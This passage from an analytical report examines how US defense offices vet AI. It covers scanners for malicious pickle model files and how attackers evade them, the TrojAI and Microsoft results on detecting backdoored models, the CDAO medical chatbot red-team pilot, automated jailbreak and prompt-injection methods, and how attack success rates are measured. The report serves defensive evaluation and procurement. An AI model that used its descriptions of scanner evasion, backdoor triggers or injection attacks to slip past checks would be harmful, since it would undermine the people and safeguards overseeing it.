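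An aging attack library makes test results look better than they are. If a secret network received Protect AI's weekly additions only once a quarter, its copy would be about a dozen updates behind just before each delivery. Developers train newer models to resist attacks that have become public, so the old attacks would succeed less often over time. The falling success rate would look like improved security even if newer attacks worked as well as ever. A test report from a classified network should give the attack library's date next to the score.

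Getting information off a classified network is also difficult. A list of attacks that work on a classified system will probably be classified too, so the vendor can't easily add them to its library or use them to correct its judge. This means customers on classified networks mostly can't improve the vendor's product just by using it, as cloud customers do.

### The advantage of being there already

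By contrast, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) states that all the products in Scale AI's Pentagon agreement are available on NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS. This is the company's own account, and the FedRAMP list can't confirm it because the list covers only unclassified services. The products include a platform that government staff can use to fine-tune, test and deploy language models on classified networks.

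An office that already uses this platform can begin testing at once, and under the agreement it can order more from Scale AI without a new competition. To bring in an outside specialist, it may need a new authorization and possibly a clearance for the company. Carroll finds that approving officials tend to favor established programs with stable funding and familiar staff, and that the early steps account for a disproportionate share of a newcomer's wait. An incumbent has finished most of those steps. So security rules push an office in a hurry toward the company that supplied the platform or the training data, even if a more independent tester has a better product.

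### Testing an unclassified copy

An office can avoid some of the delay by testing a copy of the system outside the classified network. This works almost perfectly for scanning. The office scans the model file on an unclassified machine, records the file's cryptographic fingerprint, and checks the fingerprint again after the transfer. If it matches, the scan result still holds, although a newer scanner might find something the first one missed.

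Attacks on a copy of a language model carry over less reliably to the classified system. If both use the same weights, a jailbreak that works on the copy will probably work on the classified system too. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the real system has different instructions and may search secret documents, call military software and act with its users' permissions. Prompt injection depends on all of these. A hidden command to forward a file does nothing on a copy without email access but could cause a leak on the real network. Fine-tuning on classified data also changes the weights, which can weaken guardrails that held during the earlier test.

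An unclassified development copy of a military system may save less time than an office hopes, because the copy needs its own authorization. Carroll reports that most programs secure theirs to level 5 as a precaution, since moving up from level 4 midway is disruptive. But if the underlying model is a commercial product, a vendor can attack that model on its own computers, using invented documents, without government approval. An office could sensibly start there and keep its limited time on the secret network for attacks that involve the real tools and permissions.

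### The 2026 reforms

Congress has tried to shorten the wait for authorization. Section 1521 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires department-wide deadlines, a way to appeal delays, written reasons for them and regular reports to Congress. The section does not bind the intelligence agencies' own approving officials.

The department is also changing its procedures. A risk management scheme announced in September 2025 replaces some paperwork with continuous monitoring. DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) presents a second plan, in which an outside assessor would examine a product before the department approves and monitors it. That plan began as a 90-day sprint and is becoming permanent, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*.

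These changes make updates easier to approve, which will probably help companies that already have an authorization and could help a good deal with attack libraries that need frequent refreshing. The gain for a first-time vendor is doubtful. Carroll concludes that the reforms leave the first half of the process almost untouched, including finding an official and learning what that official requires. FedRAMP's faster route does not extend to classified networks. No one can yet measure an improvement because the department has published no baseline, though the reports to Congress may eventually provide one.

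Once a system has the most critical controls, Carroll would replace the rest of the checklist with AI agents that attack the system continuously. This would create a large new market for automated red-teaming. On a secret network, however, the agents would need local models, new attacks and their own authorization.

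## Scanning model files for malicious code and hidden backdoors

Model scanners run well on classified networks, but they are useful only if they catch malicious files. In tests from 2025 and 2026, free scanners caught most of the known malicious files but also flagged many harmless ones. Detecting a backdoor in a model's weights is a separate and harder problem, and the scanners cannot do it.

### How a model file can contain a program

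A trained model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, and a description of how they fit together. Developers save the model as a file, which users load to recreate the working model. Many developers use pickle, a standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file.

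*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the instructions in a model file that matter for security. These can import a function from Python or an installed library, run that function on values stored in the file, or alter an existing object. A harmless file might import a function that builds a table of numbers and run it on the stored weights. A malicious file might import a function that runs operating system commands and give it the attacker's command, which then runs with the permissions of the program that loads the file.

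Pickle remains common because it can save almost any Python object, including unusual model designs. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3 percent). The most popular of these, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Newer formats such as safetensors and GGUF hold only data in a fixed layout, so unlike pickle files, they contain no instructions for the loading software to carry out. A buyer can remove the risk of hidden instructions in the model file by accepting only these formats, but any program files that come with the model still need checking, and the loading software could have bugs. Object detectors in the widely used YOLO family often come as pickle files, so an office buying them will probably need a scanner more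 than an office buying chatbots.

### What a scanner does

A typical scanner works in four steps:

1. It unpacks the file. Models often come in archives, such as zip files, and the scanner has to find every pickle section inside.
2. It lists the instructions in each section without carrying them out.
3. It compares the functions that the instructions would import with a set of rules. A denylist names dangerous functions, and an allowlist names safe ones.
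4. It reports anything that breaks the rules, usually with a warning level.

PickleScan, the free scanner that Hugging Face uses, combines a denylist with an allowlist. ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist, and Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, mainly on an allowlist.

The basic weakness of such lists is that the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's "getattr", which looks up part of an object by name, is useful to attackers, but rebuilding a YOLO model from its file also requires it. Hugging Face had labeled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO that used getattr. An Army office with a YOLO-based vehicle detector should therefore expect an alert even if the file is clean.

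### How well scanners perform

Two studies from 2026 compared scanners on files whose contents researchers had already checked. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) used 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. About a third of Qin and colleagues' files came from Ali and Case's collection, so the studies are only partly independent. Ali and Case also tested their own tool, ModelShield, and Qin and colleagues tested theirs, DITTO.

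| Tool | Caught, of 84 malicious | Flagged, of 252 harmless | Caught, of 92 malicious | Flagged, of 959 harmless | Could not read, of 1,051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| PickleScan | 94% | 6% | 100% | 29% | 2% |
| Fickling | 2% | 100% | 99% | 99.5% | 1% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 36% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ModelShield | 56% | 0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
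| DITTO | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The detection and false-alarm rates in the larger test exclude files that a tool could not read. This raises ModelScan's detection rate, because it could not read nine of the malicious files. If those count as misses, it caught 76 of 92, or 83 percent. PickleScan's false-alarm rate rose from 6 to 29 percent between the tests, so it depends heavily on which harmless models an organization scans. A rate that a vendor measured on its own collection may not hold for a military one. Fickling's detection rates in the two tests are too far apart to reconcile, but it flagged nearly every harmless file in both, so its default settings are little use for telling malicious files from harmless ones.

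ModelShield runs each model in isolation and records what it makes the computer do. Of the 37 malicious files it missed, 23 ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, because many of the "malicious" files in circulation are demonstrations. Another nine did not work in the test environment, including four written for Windows, and these are more worrying for a defense buyer because an attacker could likewise write code that stays inactive until it reaches a particular military system. A scanner that reads the file's instructions might still catch such code, so the two methods work best together.

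DITTO traces what the instructions in a model file would do, then uses a language model to judge whether those actions make sense for rebuilding a model. Its accuracy depends on the language model used. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though Qin and colleagues say most of those 24 were harmless demonstrations. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

Free scanners did worse on newly uploaded files. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face and two other sites in the spring of 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29 percent of these, PickleScan 56 percent, Fickling 80 percent and ModelAudit, a tool from the testing firm Promptfoo, 93 percent. One file, disguised as a version of the Qwen2 language model, gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and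 none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it.

The 41 files are only those that ModelShield found, so no other tool could have beaten it in this comparison. The true number is probably higher, since ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious files that Ali and Case confirmed in a subset of 10,000 models.

Neither study tested Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, or HiddenLayer's commercial scanner, which Microsoft uses to check models it offers to customers. The results for free tools show how hard the task is, but a defense buyer still needs its own trial to judge these products.

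### Evasion

Attackers can download free scanners too, and change a malicious file until it passes. Ali and Case collected 29 published variants of this kind, which use functions missing from the scanners' lists, use packaging that a scanner cannot open, or misuse legitimate features of AI software. ModelScan caught 9 of the 29, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19.

ModelShield caught all 29 samples, because disguising the code does not change what it does to the computer. However, the test suited this method, since every sample took a harmful action as soon as it ran.

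*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports similar gaps in the scanners on Hugging Face. PickleScan missed all of the researchers' test files. Guardian had a new rule based on one of the flaws the researchers had disclosed, but the rule also flagged harmless models that used the same feature of Keras, a popular AI library.

### Why most alerts are false

Malicious files are rare, so most alerts are false even when a scanner is accurate. Suppose an organization scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The organization gets 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so 8.7 percent of its 1,094 alerts are real.

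Actual results can be worse. When Ali and Case ran the four free scanners on the 10,000-model subset, the scanners flagged 565 models between them, of which only 8 (1.4 percent) were malicious. With DITTO's measured rates, the invented example would still produce about 700 false alerts for 100 real ones.

A program office that scans 20 files at a time has an easier task. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would get a false alert in about one batch in five, and an expert could examine the flagged file by hand. With PickleScan's 29 percent, it would get about six in every batch, and staff would probably start to ignore them. PickleScan and ModelScan make staff more likely to ignore alerts because they report only that a file imports a dangerous function, without showing what the file does with it.

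Using more scanners also produces more false alarms if the office acts on the most severe result, as Hugging Face does when it labels a file. Asking suppliers for safetensors files would probably save more work than buying a second scanner, because fewer files would need this kind of check.

### Backdoors in the weights

Suppose an attacker trains a vehicle detector to ignore any truck with a certain marking and saves it as a safetensors file. A file scanner would correctly find no malicious code, and the backdoor would do harm only when a marked truck passed the camera. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this kind of model poisoning as a distinct threat.

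The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a program called TrojAI in 2020 to find such backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. NIST prepared models with and without backdoors and gave research teams some of them for practice. It then ran the teams' detectors on models they had never seen. Each detector's score measured how reliably it rated models with backdoors as more suspicious than clean ones. A score of 0.5 was no better than guessing, and 1.0 meant it did so in every comparison.

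The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model give a particular wrong answer. It takes more computing power but did better in later rounds, when the models were larger.

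ODSCAN, a trigger inversion tool for object detectors (the type of model in the truck example), scored 0.926 in one round and 0.951 in another. It searched for patches, small patterns that an attacker could attach to a real object. Speed also mattered because teams had ten minutes to scan each model. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds, while several older tools would have needed 50 hours on average.

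The best tool for language models, BAIT, had a perfect score of 1.00. It searches for the response the attacker wants rather than the trigger. If a model has learned to repeat a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next unusually likely. BAIT tries possible first words and looks for such a chain. This works well for a backdoor with one set response, but not necessarily for one that makes a model write subtly unsafe code in many ways.

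The high scores also depended on strong backdoors. In the official language model round, every trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers later tested the four top detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors in an earlier round for smaller language models lost little accuracy on weak backdoors. But weak backdoors can still be useful to an attacker who can show a trigger to a camera repeatedly, since it does not need to work every time.

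False alarms are a problem here too. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors can mistake these shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, for planted backdoors. An enemy who discovers a shortcut can exploit it too, so the difference may not matter much to a military buyer, except that the buyer would need to repair the training data instead of looking for a saboteur.

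TrojAI's results are hard to apply to a single purchased model. Many detectors were sensitive to details of a model's training, and methods that worked on images needed substantial changes to work on text. In some of the teams' evaluations, about half the models had backdoors, whereas an office buying models would expect very few to have them. The program left larger frontier models, such as those with more than seven billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, including its weights), largely for future research. Reese and colleagues describe today's largest models as "an unsolved security challenge". The program also left out AI agents, advanced reasoning models, and speech.

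Removing a known backdoor is no easier. One TrojAI team cut the attack success rate of backdoors in language models from 98.7 to 5.8 percent, but a backdoor that works 5.8 percent of the time could still be useful to an attacker. The program found no way to guarantee that a repaired model is clean, so an office that finds a backdoor should go back to an earlier copy of the model it trusts, if it has one.

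Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were much easier to detect when testers could compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. A contract could require the contractor to supply both models, at little extra cost if the base model is public. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

### Newer detectors

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for signs of backdoors in language models and tries to reconstruct their triggers without knowing in advance what either looks like. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the scanner's results. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code.

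Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still get all 13 right about a quarter of the time. The tested models had up to 14 billion parameters, twice TrojAI's rough limit, but the results are not enough to certify a large frontier model.

Another method looks for a backdoor's trigger in the model's weights without running the model, which would suit a classified network well. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but both models in the test were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 400 million parameters. In eight more models with a countermeasure against the method, the trigger was no longer at the top of the overall ranking, although traces of it remained in the weights.

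A detector can also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose backdoor responds to a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious, but none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst could have followed up this clue, but an automated test that checked only for harmful answers would have passed the model.

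If nobody can rule out a backdoor before a model is deployed, its operators can watch for one while the model runs. One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In TrojAI's experiments, probes scored 0.998 on average when the planted response was supposed to follow the trigger immediately, and 0.865 when it could come later. But the researchers trained these probes on examples that contained the trigger, which a defender would not normally have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites scores above 0.99 for probes built without knowledge of the trigger, but those probes were tested on models that researchers had made for such experiments.

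### Signatures, hashes and component lists

Since tests cannot rule out a backdoor, buyers also need to know where a model came from and who could have changed it. Reese and colleagues recommend checks on this history, known as provenance, along with testing and monitoring.

The simplest record is a hash (or cryptographic fingerprint), a short code calculated from a file. Changing even a single weight in the file gives a different hash. If the developer publishes the hash through a trusted channel, an office can confirm that its copy matches the developer's file. A hash alone does not identify the developer, because an attacker who replaces both the file and the published hash will pass the check.

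Digital signatures help with this. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file. Checking for one protects against the attack TrojAI's designers had in mind, in which someone downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads it under a similar name. An office that required a valid signature from the expected developer would also have rejected the file passed off as Qwen2.

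But neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model behaves well. If poisoned data gave the model a backdoor during training, the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model. A dishonest employee could plant a backdoor before signing, and a thief with the secret key could sign anything. Signing a file again after fine-tuning confirms the new version but doesn't show whether the earlier model or the new data was safe.

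A component list, or AI bill of materials, covers more of the history. It names the base model, training datasets and software libraries, ideally with a version and hash for each. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, an office with such lists can quickly find every system built on it. But the list is only as reliable as the company that wrote it, and an accurate dataset entry does not show that the data is clean. According to Reese and colleagues, no single organization can realistically vet all the public data and models that developers use.

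A list can also help an office follow the law. Section 1532 of the 2026 defense act bars the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and countries the law covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A contractor could fine-tune a DeepSeek model and sell it under another name. Without a record of the base model, the office might not know to check whether the ban applied.

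### What the 2026 defense act requires

Congress addressed AI supply-chain security mainly in two sections of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required an AI security policy by June 16, 2026, that covers malicious model files, among other threats, and sets standards for testing and auditing AI systems. It also required the Defense Department to review its existing practices and report to the House and Senate armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report had to cover the use of unauthorized AI and foreign models, and whether commercial security tools could help.

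*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and insider threats. The department must write the framework's practices into its contracting rules or take similar action. The law covers model weights, training data and software for evaluating whether a system is trustworthy, so the rules could apply to testing vendors, including those whose monitoring products must be evaluated under the framework.

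Neither section mentions signatures, hashes or component lists. The department could still require them, because the law calls for protection against tampering and supply-chain attacks and for the use of industry frameworks. The department must also weigh the benefits of new contractor rules against how much they would slow AI development. The January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes speed, which suggests that the department may give a lot of weight to delays.

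It is unclear whether the department met the June and August deadlines. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI?* points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. The section required only a progress update to Congress by June 16. The framework must build on existing schemes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security. That scheme took years to come into effect, and in September 2026 the department was reviewing industry comments on how to reform it (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Contractors may therefore wait some time for settled AI rules.

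The act also requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements. The framework is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Until then, a program office can set its own contract conditions, such as requiring safetensors files, signed deliveries and access to the base model.

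## Red-teaming language models: the Pentagon's medical chatbot pilot

A model can give dangerous answers even if its file passes every scan. To find such answers, CDAO asked clinicians in the fall of 2024 to attack three language models of a kind that military doctors might use. CDAO calls this approach crowdsourced red-teaming, and it announced the results in January 2025.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes tests of AI, ran the pilot. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health care analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services, according to the official release, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. They tested the models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot, and reported over 800 potential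 vulnerabilities and biases. Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) gives the same figures.

In DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025), a Pentagon spokesperson said the participants were volunteers who worked with fictional cases rather than real patient records. The spokesperson said some of the biases they found related to patients' demographics, but would not name the models, explaining that the organizers had masked their identities to prevent bias during the evaluation.

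Clinicians were a good choice for this work because a security tester with no medical training might approve a well-written summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. But clinical skill is different from skill at attacking software, and CDAO did not say whether anyone tried, for example, to hide instructions inside a patient's record.

The published results are also thin. The 200 participants produced 800 findings, about four each, but nobody can calculate an attack success rate without the number of attempts. CDAO did not publish how serious the findings were or how they divided among the three models. Masking the models' names during the test made sense because participants might have gone easier on a brand they liked. Keeping them masked afterwards left hospitals unable to use the results to choose a product, and outsiders unable to check whether Humane Intelligence had ties to any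 of the developers.

### What CDAO has done since

CDAO also promised to turn the pilot's findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. No copy of the playbook appears to be public, though the department may be using one internally. CDAO's web page for this line of work, *AI Assurance*, at some point held only the words "Coming Soon".

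CDAO released a toolkit in December 2024. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes its assessments and tools, which help project leaders build generative AI responsibly. The guidance is useful, but completing an assessment is not the same as red-teaming the system.

CDAO officials cited work on the toolkit as one reason the department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of a GAO report from October 2026. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. CDAO officials also thought the office was unlikely to fill its vacant responsible-AI posts during its reorganization. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems.

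Meanwhile, military use of chatbots has grown greatly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025, and by the following September it had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the department had approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after "months of security testing", which could mean red-teaming, checks on how the service protects data, or both.

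Two other offices, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, have the most ambitious plan for repeated testing, a government evaluation harness called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that the planned software should take in new models automatically and work on networks with no outside connection. It should also let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, which would give clinicians a role again. Proposals were due on March 24, 2026, and no award appears to be public.

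### How attack simulation works

A vendor's automated test of the same medical chatbot would need far fewer people. It would go roughly like this:

1. Choose the harms. The vendor or the customer lists outcomes to prevent, such as recommending a drug despite a recorded allergy or revealing another patient's file.
2. Generate attacks. The software takes known tricks from a library or has a language model write new ones. It can turn one request into hundreds by changing the wording, the language or the user's supposed job.
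3. Adapt them. If the chatbot refuses, an attacking model reads the refusal and tries something else. It may begin with innocent questions and approach the forbidden one over several turns.
4. Judge the answers. A person, a simple program or another language model decides whether each answer counts as a success for the attacker.
5. Compute the attack success rate, by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts.

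Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) published an influential version of the third step in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. One model writes an attack, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the score and the answer to write an improved attack. The method often succeeded in fewer than twenty queries against the models of the time. The attacker does not need access to the target's weights, so a vendor can test a commercial model through the same interface as any customer.

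### One model, four success rates

The choices made at each step affect the final figure. Suppose a vendor chooses 100 harmful requests and tries each one ten times, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Forty attempts succeed, spread over 16 of the requests, and 30 of those successes come from the 30 requests about drug doses. A strict judge excludes another 50 answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful.

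| What the vendor reports | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts, leaving out drug doses | 10 of 700 | 1.4% |
| Share of attempts | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Share of attempts, with a lenient judge | 90 of 1,000 | 9% |
| Share of requests that succeeded at least once | 16 of 100 | 16% |

All four figures describe the same model on the same day, and the highest is more than eleven times the lowest. A vendor that wants to sell guardrails has a reason to report 16 percent, while the model's supplier might prefer 1.4 percent.

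*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that many automated judges overstated success compared with human ratings, partly because they counted answers that went along with a request without giving any real help. Even a fairly accurate judge distorts a low success rate. If 10 of 1,000 answers are truly harmful, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, it will report about 29 successes, or 2.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If the developer then fixes all ten, the judge will still report about 2 percent.

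Extra tries have just as large an effect. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the government body now called CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff used prompt injection against an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single try at each attack worked 57 percent of the time on average. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so the staff also repeated each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if any try worked. The average success rate rose to 80 percent.

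Some researchers allow many more tries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reported an 89 percent success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o, counting an attack as successful if any of 10,000 altered versions of a request worked. This is a sensible way to measure what a patient attacker could do, but comparing the result with a single-try rate for another vendor's model would not show that GPT-4o was weaker.

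*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the claims based on them, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. Using the same judge for both models helps, but may not be enough. For example, a judge that treats medical disclaimers as refusals will rate a model as safer if it adds a disclaimer to every answer, including the harmful ones.

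A contract can deal with much of this by requiring the vendor to hand over the list of harms, every attack and answer, the number of tries for each request, and the judge's instructions. The office could then have clinicians rate a few hundred of the answers to see how often the judge is wrong.

### What zero successes can prove

The best result a vendor can report is that no attack worked. Even if it made 1,000 attempts and all of them failed, the true success rate may still be above zero.

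To find the highest success rate that fits the result, let p be the chance that each try succeeds. The chance that 1,000 independent tries all fail is (1 − p) raised to the power 1,000, which equals 5 percent when p = 0.003, or 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, all 1,000 tries would fail less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 0.3 percent the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing three by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of this bound.

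Even at a rate of 0.3 percent, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because the same equation gives a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 fail. The true rate could be much lower than the bound. At 0.01 percent, the same attacker would succeed only about 10 percent of the time. The test cannot distinguish between these two cases. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the vendor would need about 58,000 tries without a success.

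If an enemy sent one email with hidden instructions to each of 2 million users of a service like GenAI.mil, and the chatbot read every email and obeyed 0.3 percent of the time, about 6,000 of the attacks would work. Filters would probably catch many identical emails, but the attacker would need only a few successes.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true of generated attacks. If a simulator produces 1,000 attempts by rewording 50 ideas 20 times each, and the versions of each idea tend to succeed or fail together, the vendor has run something closer to 50 tests, and the upper bound is about 6 percent. A buyer should therefore ask how many different kinds of attack a test included, as well as the total number of attempts.

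More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A thousand failed attempts in English are weak evidence that attacks in Korean would fail, and a thousand failed typed questions are almost no evidence that instructions hidden in a referral letter would. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the missing kinds of attack had no chance of being included.

### Evidence from contests and determined attackers

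*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary tests miss a good deal. It describes a large contest in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Of the 1.8 million attacks submitted, more than 60,000 worked, or only about 3 percent. But when the researchers collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so a good shared library of attacks can be valuable to a vendor.

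Attacks designed for a particular target work even better. In the AI Safety Institute's test, the strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time, while the best new attack that red-teamers developed against that model worked 81 percent of the time. A tester who had run only the existing attacks would have thought the agent fairly secure.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 12 recently published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated search and human testers, and got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. They had more computing power and expertise than most attackers, and some of their methods used access to the model's inner workings that an outsider would not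 have. However, a foreign intelligence service might have similar resources, and could get that access if the military used a model with public weights. A defense buyer should therefore give this study more weight than a company running a shopping assistant would.

The models in these studies are now old, but the problem remains. In a covert test published in November 2026, GAO used common techniques to bypass the safeguards of four leading commercial chatbots.

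Research comparing human and automated attackers is less consistent. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on a site where people practice attacking AI. Automated attacks succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent, although people working manually were sometimes much faster on puzzles that needed creativity. Only about 5 percent of users automated their attacks, and they may simply have been the most skilled. The puzzles also had clear solutions, so solving them is easier to automate than finding a subtle error in a medical summary.

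By contrast, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that human attackers succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defenses that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. However, the human attackers had many turns with the model and the automated attacks had only one, so some of the difference comes from the length of the conversation. Newer simulators can also hold long conversations.

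Both studies also came from companies that sell the method their results favored. Dreadnode, which makes tools for automated attacks, produced the first, and Scale AI, which offers human red-teaming, led the second. The results may well be right for the tasks they used, but they wouldn't justify dropping either method.

### Claims to cover a catalog of attacks

Vendors often describe their coverage by pointing to a public catalog. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains a popular one called ATLAS. ATLAS lists attackers' goals, called tactics, and the techniques they use to reach them, many with examples from real incidents or research. Promptfoo, for instance, maps its automated tests to ATLAS tactics so that a customer can run the tests for each tactic.

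Such a mapping helps a buyer notice when a whole type of attack is missing, and it gives vendors a common vocabulary. But a vendor can truthfully say that it tests for a technique after writing a single test, which is rarely enough.

ATLAS, for example, treats prompt injection as a single technique, with separate entries for instructions that the attacker types in and instructions that arrive through other material. A hospital's chatbot might read emails, referral letters, scanned forms and web pages. If an attacker could use any of these four channels, write in any of five languages, and aim either to steal a record or to change a recommendation, there would be 40 combinations. A vendor can test just one of them, with a single English email, and still mark the technique as covered in its brochure.

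A simulator that only sends prompts cannot cover other ATLAS entries, such as the research an attacker does before an attack, the tools the attacker acquires, and the poisoning of training data. A claim that such a product covers all of ATLAS is therefore wrong, unless the vendor means only the techniques that apply to prompts.

The ATLAS catalog also leaves out some failures that matter to the customer. It covers what attackers do, so it does not include a summary that omits an allergy when nobody is attacking. The demographic biases that clinicians found in CDAO's pilot would not show up as a gap in ATLAS coverage either. A program office should start by listing what could go wrong in its own work, then check that list against the catalog. For each technique in the catalog, it can ask the vendor how many distinct attacks it ran, through which channels, and whether the attacks adapted to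 the model's answers.

### The case for repeatable tests

Vendors can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that models change constantly, so a careful human test of last spring's version may not apply to this autumn's. An update that makes a chatbot more helpful can also make it easier to talk into giving dangerous answers. Engineers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. CDAO could not gather 200 clinicians for every new release within the department's 30-day deadline, but a simulator can repeat its attacks overnight. Dynamo AI's Army contract includes automated stress tests that could be used this way.

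Repeating the same test also avoids most of the problems with comparing rates. If the harms, attacks, number of tries and judge stay the same, a change in the rate probably reflects a change in the model. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 independent attacks worked before an update and 6 percent worked after it. Chance would almost never produce such a rise, so the office should hold the update back and find out why. A rise from 2 to 2.5 percent could easily be chance. The vendor has to keep the judging model fixed because an unannounced upgrade to it could produce a false regression or hide a real one.

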